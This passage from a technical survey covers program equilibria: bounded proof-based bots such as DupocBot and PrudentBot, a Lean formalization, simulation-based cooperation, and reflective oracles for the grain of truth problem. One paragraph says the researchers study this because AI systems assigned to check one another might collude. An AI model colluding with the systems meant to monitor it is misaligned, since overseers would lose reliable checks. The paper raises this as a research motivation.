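The threshold in Critch's theorem is an ordinary number, though Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, worried that it might not be. PA has non-standard models, structures that satisfy all its axioms but also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. If the threshold were one of these elements, no real program could have a high enough limit. But the objection interprets "there is a threshold" inside such a model, whereas in Critch's theorem it is a statement about PA made from outside. Stevens was still right that the application needs a limit that programs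 can reach in practice, and the theorem alone doesn't provide one.

Levine turned this into an open problem for mathematicians, asking how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require if □P → P has a proof of *k* symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two given programs, running the bounded proof search on a computer, and recording the smallest *k* at which the programs cooperate. One could then check whether this *k* grows polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions.

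Levine also proposes a more theoretical starting point, which is to calculate the threshold for two bounded FairBots in a specific system. He asks people to establish "the internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". He doesn't explain in his statement of the problem what needed repair, but it is most likely step 3. Critch assumes that the length limit in fact outgrows the proof constructed there, but the system has to carry out this step itself, so it must also be able to prove that the limit outgrows the proof. PA cannot always do so. For example, a function could equal *k* as long as no proof of fewer than *k* symbols leads to a contradiction in PA, and stop growing if one does. If PA is consistent, this function grows forever, but PA cannot prove that it does.

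The natural fix is to require that the system can prove the inequality. If this was the flaw, it did not affect the cooperation of two DupocBots, because their limit is *k*, and PA can prove that *k* eventually outgrows any fixed power of its logarithm. Duclaux and colleagues have also computer-checked a complete proof that the two cooperate.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a larger family of bounded programs in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022), and collected open problems about them. In several cases the problem was simply to work out how two programs play against each other. Besides DupocBot, the family includes:

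- CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects;
- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's cooperation;
- DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection.

Duclaux and colleagues took up four of the open problems. They work at ETH Zürich, Oxford, Toronto and other research institutions, and none lists an affiliation with MIRI. Critch, Dennis and Russell had listed assumptions about the proof system without specifying one, so Duclaux and colleagues first defined a system they call S. It consists of PA, two constants that stand for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom stating that one constant equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. They measure the length of a proof in symbols.

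They settled the match between DupocBot and CupodBot with an argument they call transposition, which uses the symmetry between the two constants.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of PA don't mention them, the added axiom treats them alike, and the rules of logic work the same way for any constant. The result is therefore a valid proof of the exchanged sentence, with exactly the same length.
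2. Now exchange the two actions throughout a program's source code, including in the sentence that it tries to prove. This turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and CupodBot into DupocBot.
3. By step 1, a program's search succeeds exactly when the exchanged program's search does. So if both players' programs undergo the exchange, both players' actions switch.
4. In a match between DupocBot and CupodBot, the exchange only makes the two programs trade places. CupodBot must therefore play the opposite of whatever DupocBot plays.
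5. This leaves two possibilities. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, since S proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 is difficult because a sentence refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the two constants doesn't change an ordinary number. A sentence about DupocBot would therefore still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by giving each program a name that contains the constants, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

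In this match, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program can prove its statement within its limit. Each falls back on its default, so in Howard's game DupocBot gets 3 points and CupodBot gets 0.

The level method for modal agents gives the same result for the versions without a length limit. At level 0 FairBot cooperates and its counterpart defects, and from level 1 onwards FairBot defects and its counterpart cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues extended this result by proving that it also holds with a length limit of any size. Their proof depends on the exact symmetry of S. In a system where statements about cooperation had slightly shorter proofs than statements about defection, one search might succeed where the other fails, and the argument would no longer apply.

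### An error about DIMCID

Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program once its length limit is large enough. This contradicts an earlier statement by Critch, Dennis and Russell that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which looks plausible because DIMCID's cooperation would hardly cause CooperateBot to defect.

DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. If S proves that DIMCID defects, then S also proves this statement, because an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. So if "DIMCID defects" is provable, it is true, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that it is provable. The argument does not depend on what the opponent does.

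The refutation applies the technique of the original FairBot proof to a new problem. It also settles another of the open problems by showing that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other, because DupocBot cannot prove the false statement that DIMCID cooperates.

### Proving that a search failed

Many of the remaining matches depend on whether one program can prove that another program's search failed. Duclaux and colleagues show why this is difficult with AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one within a length limit. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement that it defects is therefore true but has no proof within the limit. A proof that the search failed would also show that AntiBot defects, so such a proof cannot always fit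 within the search's length limit.

A program called CupodTrollBot shows how this affects DupocBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it identifies by looking for a proof that its opponent's text is identical to CupodBot's. When it plays DupocBot, the texts differ, so it finds no proof and cooperates. A person can see this immediately, but DupocBot has to prove, in at most *k* symbols, that no proof of a false equation exists, which amounts to proving that S contains no contradiction up to about length *k*.

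S can prove for any particular number *n* that no proof of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction, since this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of this proof in symbols must be at least *n* raised to some small positive power. Nobody knows whether a proof of about *n* symbols exists. If none does, DupocBot defects against CupodTrollBot, but if DupocBot finds its proof, they cooperate.

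The same question arises for PrudentBot, which must check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The original makes this check in the stronger system PA+1, but a bounded version can use only a larger limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues constructed a bounded PrudentBot, which answers one of the open problems, but they could not determine whether it cooperates with copies of itself.

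| Match | Actions, in the order of the names | Status in S |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DupocBot | CC | Proved for large *k* |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DC | Proved for every *k* |
| DupocBot and DIMCID | DD | Proved for large *k* |
| DupocBot and CupodTrollBot | CC or DC | Depends on proof length |
| PrudentBot and DupocBot | CC or DD | Depends on proof length |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | CC or DD | Depends on proof length |
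| CupodBot and CIMCIC | CC, DD or CD | Depends on proof length |

So far, the bounded theory shows that FairBot cooperates with itself, but not that PrudentBot does. Extending the result to PrudentBot depends on a question about proof lengths that logicians were already studying in the 1980s.

### Proofs checked by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalized their proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took around two months. They designed the definitions and main statements themselves, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of those lines prove one property, that S can check its own proofs using limited resources, which Critch had assumed in a stronger form.

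Language models wrote the proofs, but this doesn't matter because the kernel accepts only valid ones. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions describe the programs people have in mind, so readers still have to judge this. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions for them to examine.

A. M. Berns had already formalized the 2014 theory of modal agents in Lean, as part of the Formalized Agent Foundations library. Like the original paper, Berns's formalization places no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues say theirs is the first formalization in which proof length matters.

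They also used their results to study which programs might survive competition. They worked out the outcome of every match between eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot, DefectBot and several that simulate their opponents. Where an outcome depended on the open question about proof length, they assumed the proof doesn't fit within the limit. Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

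The resulting game has equilibria in which both players cooperate, equilibria in which both defect, and one in which they choose at random and both cooperate 11 times out of 18. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it with a probability of at least 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. Every population started from a random mixture of programs and ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program. With the opposite assumption about proof length, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. In one of three other sets of programs they tried, the figure was 97.5%.

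These simulations partly answer the complaint that FairBot's cooperation is only one equilibrium among many, since populations repeatedly reached that equilibrium even though universal defection was also stable. But the researchers chose the starting programs, and selection could act only on those. They study the subject largely because they worry that AI systems assigned to check one another might collude, and they found that programs generally cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

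### Cooperation by simulation

Howard dismissed mutual simulation because two programs that simulate each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem without using proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, each run has probability ε of being the last, so the chain averages 1/ε runs, counting the first. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6%. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

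Oesterheld's program can be exploited a little, because it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. If its opponent in Howard's game cooperates with probability *p*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the opponent's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. With ε = 0.05, the opponent averages 1.1 points by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. For any ε below one half, the opponent still does best by cooperating, so two copies of the program form an equilibrium.

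Such a program could follow rules other than copying. The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε, and copying the opponent corresponds to tit for tat. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) that each program sees only the immediately preceding step, so its rule can depend only on the opponent's last action. This allows a much narrower range of equilibria than Tennenholtz's theorem does for programs that compare texts.

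In games with more than two players, simulations can multiply without end. If each of three programs simulated both of the others, then with ε = 0.05 each run would start 1.9 further runs on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer developed more general programs and proved a counterpart of Tennenholtz's theorem for programs that can all read the same random numbers. They also showed that simulation cannot achieve everything in the theorem without this shared randomness.

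Simulation solves the same problem as FairBot by a different method. It is more practical for someone writing a program today, because running 20 programs is feasible and searching all proofs up to a great length is not. Levine reports that proponents of simulation also consider it more robust and "less mind-bending". FairBot still has the advantage that no opponent can exploit it, provided that its proof system is sound.

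Oesterheld showed in a 2022 note, using a short application of Löb's theorem, that the two kinds of program can also cooperate with each other. Suppose PA proves that Oesterheld's program certainly cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. Oesterheld's program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot, so the statement is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement. A player who submits FairBot therefore doesn't need to know which of the two techniques the other player has chosen.

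Language models give programs another way to respond to each other's code. Lin and colleagues, who had objected that other agents cannot interpret neural networks, had language models write strategies as readable source code and revise them in response to an opponent's code. Their method keeps Tennenholtz's idea of strategies that depend on other strategies, but it loses the guarantee of a proof because a language model can misread a program. Applying FairBot's approach to the language models themselves would be much harder. Duclaux and colleagues say the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks is a main obstacle to using the theory for AI safety. They expect that tools for analysing a network's internal computations could help one system reason about how another will behave.

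## Reflective oracles: agents that reason about agents like themselves

FairBot can read its opponent's code and knows the rules of the game it plays. An agent that learns from experience has a harder task, because it has to find out what the world is like, including any other agents in it, while those agents may be trying to learn about it in turn. AIXI, the usual model of an ideal learner, cannot represent this situation.

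### Why AIXI cannot meet its equal

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that might be producing its observations and rewards. It gives each program a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the program's shortest description, so simpler programs get more weight. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each observation and reward, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

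No program can implement AIXI. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although some limit-computable agents come within any chosen margin of its performance. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, so it leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI. Adding more hypotheses doesn't obviously help. A Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environments it considers, so an agent that considers more powerful environments becomes more powerful itself and still leaves out environments that contain its equals.

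### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had already encountered the same difficulty. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who repeat one game forever. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, learns from their moves, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

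The condition is hard to meet because the other agents' strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a prior over the same class of strategies. Alice's best response to her prior has to be in that class, because otherwise Bob has ruled out the strategy she actually uses. The same is true of Bob's best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

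Leike gives a small example of a list of strategies that contains the best response to any prior over the list. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, strategy number *t* cooperates until round *t* or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who is sure that the opponent will first defect in round 10 should defect from round 9, unless the player discounts the future steeply, and strategy number 9 does this. Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, means the list no longer contains every best response. A player who thinks the opponent may be playing tit for tat can gain by cooperating again after a round of mutual defection, and no strategy on the list does that.

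Much larger classes fail for other reasons. The set of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every strategy positive probability. A prior can give every computable strategy positive probability, but the best response to such a prior is generally not computable, which is the same problem AIXI has.

The conflict is sharpest in matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails, but then the first would have predicted tails and chosen it, so no pair of choices is consistent. Binmore concluded from such cases that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game, and that perfect rationality is therefore unattainable.

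### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided this conclusion by letting predictions be random in exactly the cases where a definite prediction would refute itself. Their oracle answers questions about machines that can flip coins and query the same oracle. In its later, general form, a query consists of a machine *T*, an input *x*, and a threshold probability *p*, and the oracle answers, roughly, whether *T* outputs 1 on input *x* with probability greater than *p*.

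An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query, where the probabilities are those of *T* running with this very oracle:

- If *T* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
- If *T* outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − *p*, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.
- In all other cases it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

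If *T* always stops with a 0 or a 1, the last rule applies only when *T* outputs 1 with probability exactly *p*. If *T* may run forever, the rule can apply to a range of thresholds. For example, suppose *T* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can give either answer for thresholds in between.

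A machine can use these answers to find another machine's probabilities to any precision. It starts with a threshold of one half, moves up or down by a quarter depending on the answer, and keeps halving the step. For the machine that sometimes never stops, this search settles on a value between 0.3 and 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs.

### The liar

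The obvious problem for such an oracle is a machine that queries it about the machine's own output and then outputs the opposite. Let *L* be a machine that queries the oracle about *L* with a threshold of one half, and outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. *L* can obtain its own code by quining, as Howard's MIRROR does.

Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. Then *L* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*.

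1. If *r* is less than ½, then *L* outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½. The oracle must then answer 1 with certainty, so *r* = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. If *r* is greater than ½, then *L* outputs 0 with a probability greater than ½. The oracle must then answer 0 with certainty, so *r* = 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. If *r* = ½, then *L* outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. This equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer at random, and *r* = ½ is allowed.

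Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. The same argument works for other thresholds. If *L* asks about a threshold of 0.7, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that *L* outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

A consistent value of *r* exists even if the machine queries the oracle many times. If it makes 101 queries and outputs the opposite of the majority answer, its output probabilities still vary smoothly with *r*, and *r* = ½ is still consistent. To rule out every consistent value, the machine would need access to *r* itself, and its output probabilities would have to jump as *r* changes. It can only sample the oracle's answers.

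### Why such an oracle exists

The liar is a single machine, but a reflective oracle has to satisfy its rules for all machines at once, including machines that query it about each other in long loops. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

An assignment gives each query a probability that the oracle answers 1, and each machine a probability that it outputs 1. Arbitrarily chosen probabilities will be inconsistent with one another, but two rules correct them.

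1. A query's new number is 1 if the machine's number is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.
2. A machine's new number comes from following its computation for one step. If the step is a fair coin flip, the new number is the average of the numbers for the two possible continuations. If the step is an oracle query, it is their average weighted by the query's number. If the machine stops, it is the output itself.

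Some assignments have several permitted corrections. If an assignment is one of its own permitted corrections, then all its numbers agree and its query numbers describe a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists. The theorem requires that every assignment has at least one permitted correction and that any mixture of two permitted corrections of the same assignment is also permitted. It also requires that if a sequence of assignments and a sequence of their permitted corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is a permitted correction of the limit of the assignments.

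The oracle needs randomness because of the requirement about mixtures. If it could answer only 0 or 1 at the threshold, a half-and-half mixture of the two would not be permitted, and the theorem would not apply. The liar machine shows that the theorem's conclusion would also be false. Machines that run forever are not a problem. If a machine loops through the same states, each state only needs to have the same number as the next, so any number is consistent.

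The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues gave a more concrete method for a finite set of queries whose machines ask only about one another. If there are *n* queries and each machine calls the oracle at most *B* times, they construct an ordinary game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium of that game gives consistent answers. For the liar alone, the game has three players.

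### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

The connection with games also holds in the other direction. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. The environment is a program that contains the agent, and possibly other agents, as ordinary parts. The agent follows causal decision theory, which rates each action by what would happen if only that action changed.

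The environment may contain agents that are also trying to compare their options by running their environment, so the agent can't compare its own options this way. It can describe a machine *E* that computes the utility *u*₁ of taking action 1 and the utility *u*₀ of taking action 0, and then outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2. This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent queries the oracle about *E* with a threshold of one half and takes the answer as its action.

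In the simplest case, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these payoffs have utilities of 1 and 0.75, *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.375. This is below one half, so the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. The agent decides with a single call to the oracle and never runs *E*. Any machine that simulates the agent therefore finishes quickly, which avoids the endless regress of Howard's simulators.

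In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins with probability *b* if it chooses heads and 1 − *b* if it chooses tails, so its machine outputs 1 with probability (*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1)/2, which is *b*. A similar calculation gives 1 − *a* for the second player's machine.

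If *b* were above one half, the oracle's answer would make the first player choose heads, so *a* would be 1. The second player's machine would then never output 1, so the oracle's answer would make that player choose tails, and *b* would be 0. If *b* were below one half, *a* would be 0 and *b* would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *b* must be exactly one half. By the same reasoning, so must *a*, which gives the game's only Nash equilibrium. The argument has the same structure as the liar paradox, but involves two machines.

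Fallenstein and colleagues proved that, in general, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. The players here are ordinary programs inside a larger program, and the randomness comes from the oracle, whereas game theorists usually list the players separately and allow them to randomize.

Unlike two FairBots, two of these agents defect against each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each evaluates its own options with the other's action held fixed. They defect even though each can in effect predict the other as well as anyone could.

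The theorem also doesn't explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. If two drivers must each choose a side of the road, one oracle sends both to the left and another sends both to the right. The players' expectations match without any learning because they come from the same oracle.

### A class that contains its own best reasoners

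*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) added learning to the work on reflective oracles. Leike was at the Australian National University, and the other two were at MIRI, which had also supported his travel and some workshops he ran. Hutter, who was outside MIRI, had listed the grain of truth problem as open in 2009, and the paper solved it using reflective oracles, which came from MIRI.

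The three first showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries. At stage *k* it looks for answers to the first *k* queries, using only probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each machine for at most *k* steps to check that nothing has yet contradicted the rules. If the answers pass, it refines them at the next stage. If no refinement passes, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the algorithm revises any given answer only finitely often, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle. The algorithm can't get stuck permanently, because the earlier theorem guarantees that a full oracle exists and its rounded values always pass.

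It follows that a reflective oracle can't decide which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use this to calculate the limit-computable oracle's probabilities to within one third, without querying it. The machine could then work out which answer the oracle is more likely to give about the machine itself, and always output the opposite. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to answer with certainty too, and the answer would be wrong.

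Leike and colleagues then used the class of all environments that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can generate. When a machine might never produce its next output, the oracle fills in the missing probability as described above. This class has the two properties that AIXI's hypotheses lack.

- A Bayesian mixture of all the environments in the class is itself in the class.
- For every environment in the class, some machine with the oracle acts optimally in it.

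The proof that optimal agents exist reuses the 2015 technique. Leike and colleagues replaced the utilities of single actions with the total future reward that each action can lead to, built the machine that outputs 1 with probability (difference + 1)/2, and used the oracle's answer to choose the action. Together, the two properties mean that the class contains the agents that are Bayes-optimal with respect to it. An environment containing several such agents is therefore among the hypotheses that each of them already considers. Later work has kept this aim, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a related oracle for universal predictors that are part of the world they predict.

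These agents can be limit-computable because the oracle can be, which makes them easier to approximate than AIXI. One reason is that AIXI has to determine whether two actions are exactly tied, whereas the oracle may break a tie either way.

### Learning in an unknown game

In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied to players who know which repeated game they are in. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved this, and supplied a proof.

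If the agents don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they learn to play well. Suppose two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Each could do better. But each may have a prior that gives the truth positive probability while giving high probability to worlds in which any departure from its routine brings zero reward forever. As long as the routine brings enough reward, neither agent risks departing from it, so neither discovers its mistake.

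Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over a long stretch, then draws again. It therefore sometimes tests hypotheses it considers unlikely by acting on them. Leike and colleagues proved that if all agents use Thompson sampling over their class, then for any ε greater than zero, the probability that an agent is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The result holds in every computable environment with any finite number of agents, and the agents need not know at the start that the others exist. In matching pennies, both agents end up choosing heads about half the time.

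The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares an agent only with the best it could still achieve given what has already happened. An agent that ruined its prospects while exploring can therefore satisfy it. Agents also don't learn how others would respond in situations that never arise. Convergence to equilibrium doesn't imply cooperation either. As Leike notes in his thesis, permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and which equilibrium two Thompson samplers reach depends on their priors and on chance.

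### How the result avoids earlier impossibility proofs

Several economists had proved that no class of strategies can combine certain attractive properties. John Nachbar's result, as Leike presents it, assumes among other things that every randomizing strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the randomizing one takes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective class violates this assumption. If all the machines are numbered, one strategy in the class uses the oracle in round *t* to find out what machine *t* would do, then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is machine *t* for some *t*, so in round *t* it takes an action that the oracle-using strategy never takes in that round.

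Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued differently, by adding a small random amount to each payoff. Rational players randomize only between options of exactly equal value, and exact ties then have probability zero. The players therefore stop randomizing, and in matching pennies they either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Leike replies that the reflective class is countable and so doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make two options exactly equal because it determines the output probabilities of machines that never stop. The reply is correct, but it makes equilibrium depend on an oracle whose arbitrary choices happen to balance the players' beliefs exactly.

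### Limits of the result

Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical". Their algorithm for the oracle converges, but it provides no measure of how close its current answers are to the limit. It is also too slow to be practical, since at stage 10 there are 1,025 possible values for each of ten queries, or about 10³⁰ combinations before any checking. They suggested that practical methods could be derived from the result because it allows approximation, but limit-computability alone gives little reason to expect this.

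There are also many reflective oracles. They lead to different equilibria and fill in missing probabilities differently, so the class of environments depends on which oracle is used. Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

The most serious limitation is that all the agents must use the same oracle. Two FairBots can cooperate if their proof systems overlap, but agents with different reflective oracles may make inconsistent predictions about each other. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people. They find it more plausible for a single agent predicting its own future behaviour, and perhaps for members of a common culture or the parts of one mind.

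## Reflective oracles in later work on universal agents

Wyeth and colleagues found a shared oracle easiest to accept when a single agent predicts itself, and much of the recent work on reflective oracles concerns that case. This work is part of research on universal agents, which are idealized learners such as AIXI that start from a prior over every computable hypothesis.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define variants of AIXI and of Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction behind AIXI. The solution to the grain of truth problem followed in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, in their history of the problem, give their own preprint of August 2025 as the next step. Work on it had started well before then. Cole Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, had a grant dated September 2023 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement,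 and the manuscript is dated September 2024. His co-authors were Hutter, at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Leike (by then at Anthropic) and Taylor (at the Median Group), who had both co-written the 2016 paper.

In November 2025, Hutter and twelve members of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team posted *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. None of them wrote the original papers on reflective oracles. In August 2026, Damini Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* turned from agents back to pure prediction. Kusum wrote it as a fellow of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Her mentors were Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar of AIXI Labs.

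### Games with more than two moves

The original oracle answers questions about machines that output 0 or 1, but rock, paper, scissors has three moves. Leike and colleagues handled such games by writing every move as a string of bits, which works but forces every algorithm to operate one bit at a time. Wyeth and colleagues instead changed the oracle so that each query also names a symbol. For example, an algorithm can query whether a machine outputs "rock" with probability greater than *p*.

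Machines that may run forever complicate this. Suppose a machine outputs "rock" with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. An oracle that treated each symbol separately could answer as if "rock" had probability 0.8 and the other two moves had 0.4 each, which adds up to 1.6. The new definition requires the oracle to assign each symbol a single probability, at least as high as the machine's real probability of outputting it, and these probabilities must add up to 1. For this machine, the oracle could assign 0.6 to "rock" and 0.3 and 0.1 to the other two moves. It then answers every threshold question according to these numbers and may randomize only when the threshold equals one of them. The fixed-point theorem from 2015 again guarantees that such an oracle exists, and a modified version of the 2016 search shows that one is limit-computable.

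Players may also have different sets of actions, and the environment outputs observations and rewards instead of actions. Wyeth and colleagues therefore used a single "typed" oracle, whose probabilities add up to 1 within each set of symbols. A separate oracle for each set wouldn't work, because the oracles would have to answer questions about one another.

With this oracle they covered any computable game, including one endless game in which rewards depend on the whole history and each player sees only part of it. If the players don't know which game they are in, Thompson sampling still brings each of them close to a best response, as in 2016. The proof requires each sampler to be a machine with the oracle, so that the other players' hypotheses include it. A machine with the oracle must therefore be able to estimate the sampler's prior weights to any precision, and the weights must add up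 to 1. If they added up to only 0.9, the sampler's first draw would fail one time in ten and leave it with no environment to act on.

Wyeth and colleagues repaired the 2016 argument for the case of known repeated games. The 2016 proofs dealt with Thompson samplers, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players are plain Bayesians, who explore only when they expect to gain from it. The 2016 paper had also wrongly claimed that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. The repaired result implies that in matching pennies, two Bayesians who care mostly about the current round eventually play almost as if they were flipping coins, even though a Bayesian always has a best response that involves no randomness.

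### A predictor that belongs to its own class

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires players to give some probability only to the strategies their opponents actually use. But Wyeth and colleagues wanted players who start out not knowing what others will do, so the players' beliefs had to give some probability to every strategy in the class. The natural way to form such beliefs is to average all the strategies, giving simpler ones more weight. A machine with the oracle must be able to compute these beliefs too, because the players' best responses depend on them. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had shown in 2015 that it can do so if the weights can be computed to any precision. But programs can approximate Solomonoff's simplicity weights only from below, and the weights add up to less than 1.

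The forecast probability of a next symbol is the average probability of the history with that symbol added, divided by the average probability of the history so far. If the estimate of the divisor can still rise, the quotient can still fall, so a machine can't safely use the quotient's current value to choose an output. Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem with a machine *Q* that uses its own probabilities as the divisor. For a plain sequence of symbols, let *w* be the weight of a hypothesis *π*, let *π*(*h*) be the probability that *π* gives to a history *h*, and let *ha* be *h* followed by the symbol *a*.

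1. *Q* obtains its own code by quining and uses the oracle to find *Q*(*h*), the probability that *Q* itself gives to the history so far. The oracle answers without running *Q*, so there is no regress.
2. *Q* outputs *a* with probability Σ *w π*(*ha*) / *Q*(*h*), where the sum runs over all hypotheses.
3. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, in which case *Q* sometimes runs forever and the oracle distributes the missing probability. This can only raise the probability of each symbol.
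4. Multiplying by *Q*(*h*) gives *Q*(*ha*) ≥ Σ *w π*(*ha*).

*Q* therefore dominates the class, meaning that for every hypothesis *π* in the class, *Q* gives every history at least *w* times the probability that *π* gives it. *Q* is also a machine with the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

### An agent that predicts its own behaviour

AIXI chooses actions by considering every possible course of future action. Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed an alternative, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI keeps one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. It estimates the reward from taking each available action now and afterwards behaving as the second mixture predicts, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Practical systems do something similar when engineers train a network to imitate the results of a compute-intensive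 search and then use the network to guide later searches.

The agent can learn to plan further ahead even though it looks only for the best single action. In its history, the agent always improves on its predicted behaviour by one step, and the self-model learns this. The predicted behaviour then already includes one step of planning, so the next improvement amounts to two steps, and so on. Catt and colleagues gave conditions under which Self-AIXI ends up planning as well as AIXI.

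One condition is a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's self-model must include the policy the agent actually follows. Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies for which this holds. Alice and Bob faced the same difficulty, but here there is only one player. Self-AIXI's policy depends on its self-model, which averages over a class that must already contain that policy.

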